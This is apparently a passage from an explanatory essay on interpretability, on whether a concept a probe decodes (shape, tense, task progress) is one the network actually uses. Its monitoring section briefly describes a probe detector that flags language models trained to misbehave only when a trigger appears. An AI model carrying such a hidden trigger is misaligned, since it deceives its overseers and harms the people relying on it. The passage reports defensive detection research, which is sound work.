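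LEACE makes the average features of all shape classes equal. Because the final layer is linear, this erasure would lower the average "cat" score of cat-shaped images by exactly the amount it exceeds the average for all images. Researchers could therefore calculate this average effect from the network's ordinary outputs, without erasing anything, as long as the textures are balanced. If cat outlines raise the "cat" score relative to the other class scores, the final layer is using something that varies with shape.

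Erasing the shape information that a linear probe uses would show how many of the network's labels depend on it. Hermann and colleagues probed a ResNet-50 that labelled 15.7% of GST images by shape. If that figure fell sharply after the erasure but barely changed when researchers deleted random directions, the network must have been using the same information as the probe. If it stayed at 15.7%, those labels would have to come from shape information that linear erasure doesn't remove.

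A second test would swap activations between images. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does this in both directions between cases where a vision-language model answers from the picture, which might show a blue strawberry, and cases where it answers from general knowledge that strawberries are red. For shape, the pair could be a cat and an elephant with the same texture. If the network uses the difference in shape, exchanging only the activations in their shape subspaces should move the "cat" and "elephant" scores in opposite directions. Repeating the test in earlier layers would show where any influence begins.

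Erasing texture instead might be the most informative step. The classifier with the score 0.3s + 1.0t would then label every conflict image by shape, while one with the score 1.0t would have no basis for choosing a label. If ResNet-50's shape match rose from 15.7% to near the accuracy of a shape probe on the same pooled features, its original final layer must already have been weighting shape usefully, but texture outweighed it. If shape match stayed low, the final layer would be making little use of the shape information that the probe can find.

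## What a successful probe shows about the concepts a network uses

A network may not use a concept even if a probe can predict that concept from its activations. Researchers have often assumed that it must, and Belinkov notes that some took linear probes in particular to reveal features the network itself uses. That view has some basis, because the next layer also starts by computing weighted sums and could compute the same one as the probe, but it doesn't have to.

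"The network uses shape" combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the evidence about shape in texture-biased ImageNet networks.

| Claim about a concept | Evidence it needs | Evidence for shape |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode it | The probe beats chance on held-out images | Yes. A probe on ResNet-50 identified the shape class of 66.2% of GST images, where chance is 6.25% |
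| The result doesn't come from the probe or the architecture alone | The probe does worse on an untrained network, or with scrambled labels | Yes for silhouettes in ordinary photographs. Nobody seems to have tested it for the shape class of GST images |
| Later layers could read it | The information reaches those layers in a form they can use | Partly. Some shape information reaches the final layer, but less than a probe can read before pooling |
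| The output depends on it | Changing the information inside the network changes the class scores | Untested inside the network. Tests with altered images show that local contour affects the labels |

A concept can meet a stronger condition without meeting a weaker one. A network might use contour information that can be decoded just as well from random filters, so comparing it with an untrained network would show no difference. In Huang and Chang's counting experiment, some activations affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them.

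### Scrambled labels

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so part of its accuracy may come from what it learned during training. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Then they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb, for example. ELMo can't have encoded these invented tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

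They call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe can memorise nearly any set of tags, and even the linear probe memorises a lot.

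Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. The control therefore measures how well a probe memorises, and may miss other ways a probe could learn the task by itself.

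Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build such a control for whole sentences, which rarely repeat. Photographs have the same problem, but the GST set does contain repeated items, because each of its 160 object photographs appears with several textures. A control task could give each object photograph a random class and keep that class for all its versions. If, as the size of the splits suggests, three quarters of Hermann and colleagues' held-out images reused an object photograph from training, a perfect memoriser would score

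75% + 25% × 1/16 = 76.6%

Probes for the real shape classes scored 66.2% on ResNet-50 and 77.9% on AlexNet. Their selectivity could be close to zero or very high, depending on how well they would score on the random classes.

### Encoding what the task doesn't need

A network can also encode a property that was useless for its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version on 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task, and another on the same number of ordinary pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze both networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense, testing them on verbs absent from the probes' training sentences.

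The table shows the accuracy of the tense probes for one type of network. Guessing would give 50%. The networks started with either random word vectors or pretrained ones, which are lists of numbers learned from a large amount of text.

| Starting word vectors | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Making tense useless for the task had almost no effect on how well a probe could decode it. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which the networks had before training on the task. But even with random word vectors, probes decoded tense as well from networks for which it was useless as from those for which it was useful.

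Training may not push a network to discard a property that never varies, but Ravichander and colleagues also tested one that did vary. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. Hermann and Lampinen's image networks similarly kept some information about shape when only texture predicted the label, although training made shape harder to decode.

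The network trained on mixed tenses may well use tense, and the tense experiment doesn't show otherwise. But the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that it does, because the accuracy is the same whether or not tense was useful for the network's task.

How easily a probe can extract a property might be more informative. Belinkov describes a measure of this that combines a probe's errors with its complexity. It calculates how short a code could transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one study he cites, properties that were easier to extract by this measure tended to influence the network's predictions more. But in another, the features that probes extracted well did not match those that mattered when researchers trained the network further. The shape experiments report only accuracy, so they can't show whether shape is harder to extract than texture by this measure.

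This warning is now standard advice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend probes for establishing that information is present, comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses to test with interventions. They advise against claiming that a network relies on a property because a probe can decode it, or that a property is absent because probe accuracy is low.

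### What counts as shape

A probe predicts a label that the researcher chose, and researchers have chosen quite different labels for "shape." Hermann and colleagues used the class of an object photograph, Islam and colleagues used the area an object covers, and Hermann and Lampinen used a large letter or geometric figure.

A probe could use a different shortcut to predict each label. It can predict the class of a stylised cat by recognising the original photograph, or draw a cat's silhouette by separating fur from grass. It might tell a large L from a large T by whether there is more ink at the bottom of the image or at the top. Success with one label therefore gives little reason to expect success with another. Even if probes for all three labels worked on the same network, they could be relying on unrelated features.

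The network may also organise the information differently from the researcher. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates this with a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This is possible because a number's decimal digits determine its binary digits. For example, the last decimal digit shows whether a number is odd, and therefore whether its last binary digit is 1. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show which system the brain, or a network, uses. An image network might likewise encode ears, wheels and handles without a feature for a whole outline. A probe could combine these parts to predict "cat", "car" or "cup", and a researcher could mistake the result for evidence that the network represents outlines.

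In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut of this kind while studying diagrams of labelled nodes joined by arrows. They trained probes to predict the colour of node A from the activations at each image patch. At patches that showed a coloured node, some probes reached 100% accuracy by predicting the colour shown there, without identifying whether the node was A. The researchers then added an equal number of diagrams with no node A, for which the correct answer was "absent". The shortcut disappeared because the probes now had to identify node A first.

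Researchers can also test whether a probe relies only on a particular cue by shuffling the labels among examples that match on that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

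To test a shape probe, one could shuffle the class labels among images in which the object has a similar size and position. If the probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it would be relying on the object's size and position instead of its outline.

### Decoding shape and texture from the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on recordings of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence about what patterns of neural activity represent the "decoder's dictum". They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to the content of neural representations, but they also suggest how to improve on the dictum.

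On a common view, neural activity represents something only if its function is to convey information about that thing to other brain regions, which use it to produce behaviour. A decoder can use any information in the recording, including information those regions can't use. Similarly, a probe can decode shape from a network's activations even if that information doesn't affect the class scores.

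*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, a 2024 workshop paper, provides a test case much like the image networks. The researchers showed macaque monkeys new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. The neurons responded reliably to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode.

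The researchers then used the recordings, not the monkeys' own behaviour, to choose which of two images better matched a sample image. These choices consistently favoured the image with the same texture over the one with the same shape, as strongly as choices based on the responses of artificial networks did.

People rely mainly on shape to recognise objects. If monkeys do the same with these objects, then shape decides their behaviour even though texture is easier to decode from their inferior temporal cortex. The researchers suggest that this region supplies texture-like features and that further processing, perhaps in other regions, produces the preference for shape.

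The results also show why similar activations need not lead to similar behaviour. In ResNet-50, only the final layer follows the pooled features, and its labels mostly match texture. In a monkey, many other neurons can combine the output of inferior temporal cortex in different ways. Even if both sets of activations gave equal access to shape and texture, the network could recognise objects by texture while the monkey recognised them by shape.

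However, the comparison is between human behaviour and monkey neurons. The matching task also measures overall similarity, and neither that nor the distances between images in ResNet-50 show which cue later stages use.

Another kind of evidence suggests that object structure matters more at later stages of the visual pathway. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used the responses of neurons to guide two image generators, one that tends to produce textures and one that tends to produce objects. From earlier to later stages, the results gradually shifted in favour of the object generator. This suggests that neurons at later stages respond to more than texture. It doesn't establish a preference for shape, because the generators also differ in architecture and training, and pictures of objects contain texture as well as shape.

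### Arrows that a model can't follow

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also seem to fail to use information that probes can read. Yoshida and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five nodes. The model named the colour of node A correctly 95.5% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. But it gave an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time and recognised a two-step path 55.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On flowcharts, it scored exactly 50.0% on both the arrow and path questions, as a model would if it always gave the same answer.

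The researchers report that linear probes could still decode arrow direction and paths from the model's activations. They conclude that the model may have the information but be unable to use it.

The evidence that probes can decode arrow direction is weaker than it sounds. The researchers count a probe as successful if it beats chance, and for each layer they report its accuracy at the best position in the image. Each layout has 200 test diagrams for this question. If 100 independent probes guessed the direction on 200 diagrams, the best would score about 59% on average. Neighbouring positions aren't independent, so choosing the best one probably inflates the score by less than this, but a best score slightly above 50% still shows very little. In an appendix, the researchers say that linear probes capture arrow direction and paths poorly.

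They also took the positions where the probe beat chance and replaced the activations there with an average activation. They then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. For the shape of a node, such as a circle or a pentagon, replacing the chosen positions in the last vision layer tested lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than replacing random ones. For arrow direction, the difference was only 0.6 points.

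The node shape result shows that the model needs the positions where the probe worked best, but not that it uses the information the probe reads. Those positions were around the node itself, so replacing their activations removes all information about the node there, whereas many random positions contain only white background. Erasing only the directions that encode shape would better test whether the model uses shape.

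The intervention on arrow direction couldn't have shown much, because the model's accuracy was already close to chance and could not fall much further. A more useful experiment would swap the activations that encode direction between two diagrams, or strengthen them, and check whether the answers change. If the probe decodes the arrow's direction correctly and the model's answer follows the swapped activations, the model can use the information but gives it too little weight. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using it at all.

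A language model can also encode something at one depth but respond to changes in it only at another. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations between people with different levels of expertise, from school student to professor. At layer 8 of 80, a probe identified the other speaker's level with 79% accuracy, where chance is 25%. By layer 40, its accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

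They then took the difference in activations between two conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise and added it at various layers. An effect of 1 would mean the change fully reached a probe near the end of the network. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Changes made in later layers also altered about a third of the model's five most likely next words, while changes at layer 8 altered almost none.

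Some of the rise is expected, since a change made near the end has few layers left in which to fade. Late layers can also recover information about the speaker from the rest of the conversation, so a failed change at layer 8 doesn't prove that the information there has no role. Still, the best layer for reading this information was a poor place to change the model's behaviour.

### A robot's sense of progress

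Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, measure decoding and control separately. They studied π0.5, a robot policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Their probes predict task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's time that remains. They distinguish three properties:

- **Weak decodability:** a linear probe predicts the concept on new data similar to its training data.
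- **Strong decodability:** the same probe still gives the right answer when the researchers change something that the concept should depend on.
- **Steerability:** shifting the activations along the probe's direction makes the network act as if the concept had really changed.

Progress was weakly decodable. A linear probe on the first layer of the policy's language component explained 95% of the variation in progress. Nonlinear probes did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones, so memorisation alone doesn't explain their performance.

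This linear probe failed the test of strong decodability. When the researchers changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" without changing the scene, the probe's output barely changed, even though the movements shown no longer made progress on the instructed task. The probe was probably estimating progress from the images alone. Another probe, trained on such changed instructions at a later layer, did respond to them but explained only 33% of the variation on ordinary data. Its training labels were also approximate, because the researchers labelled every example with a changed instruction as showing no progress.

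The same distinction is useful for shape. Islam and colleagues' read-outs produced good silhouettes from ordinary photographs but poor ones from stylised photographs, so for those read-outs the silhouette was weakly but probably not strongly decodable. Hermann and colleagues' shape probes came closer to strong decodability, since they mostly still worked when the texture changed.

To test steerability, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the activations z along the weights w of the original probe:

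z′ = z + (Δ / (w · w)) × w

This changes the probe's output by exactly Δ, which the researchers set to a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers showed no change in progress, and the policy's movements stayed far from the demonstration's movements a fifth of the task later. The researchers conclude that progress is decodable but not steerable.

That is a demanding test of whether the policy uses progress. The right movement later in a task depends on where the arm and the objects are, and changing one estimate of progress doesn't supply that information. The policy might use progress only to decide when to release an object and still fail this test. The researchers also tried only one direction, one layer and one size of change.

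### Monitoring and reuse

A probe can be valuable even if the network never uses the information the probe decodes. Ravichander and colleagues criticize only the use of probes to infer how a network performs its task, and accept that probes can show what information is available for other purposes.

Monitoring is the clearest case. Barez and colleagues describe a test on language models that other researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the input. The detector used the difference between the model's average activations on two made-up exchanges, one in which the assistant answered "yes" to whether it was doing something dangerous and one in which it answered "no". This difference gave a direction in the activations. Scoring new inputs along that direction separated triggered from ordinary behaviour almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99 where guessing gives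 0.5. The detector needs the two kinds of input to produce different activations, but it doesn't need the model to use that direction.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a monitor from the progress probe that had failed to steer the robot. At time t in a task that normally takes time T, the monitor calculates

V = decoded fraction remaining − (1 − t/T)

Halfway through the usual time, the expected fraction is 0.5. If the probe's output is 0.8, V is 0.3, which suggests that the robot has stalled. The monitor raises an alarm when V passes a threshold.

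The researchers disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, colour changes or obstructions. The progress monitor had never trained on disturbed runs, but it scored 0.960 at detecting them when the type of disturbance was also new to a competing detector, which scored 0.894. On unfamiliar tasks, the competitor scored 0.917 and the monitor scored 0.851.

Such a monitor works only while the probe's signal keeps its usual relationship to what the monitor is meant to detect. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original one in all 10 trials. The first-layer probe hardly responded to such changes, so a monitor built on it would probably report normal progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit.

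A successful shape probe shows that someone could build a shape classifier on the network's frozen features. Testing the network's own labels would not reveal this, nor would intervening on shape and finding no effect on those labels. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly reused ImageNet features to build a Waterbirds classifier. But success with 16 shape classes doesn't guarantee success on a larger task, as the modest gain from retraining ResNet-50's final layer on stylised images suggests.
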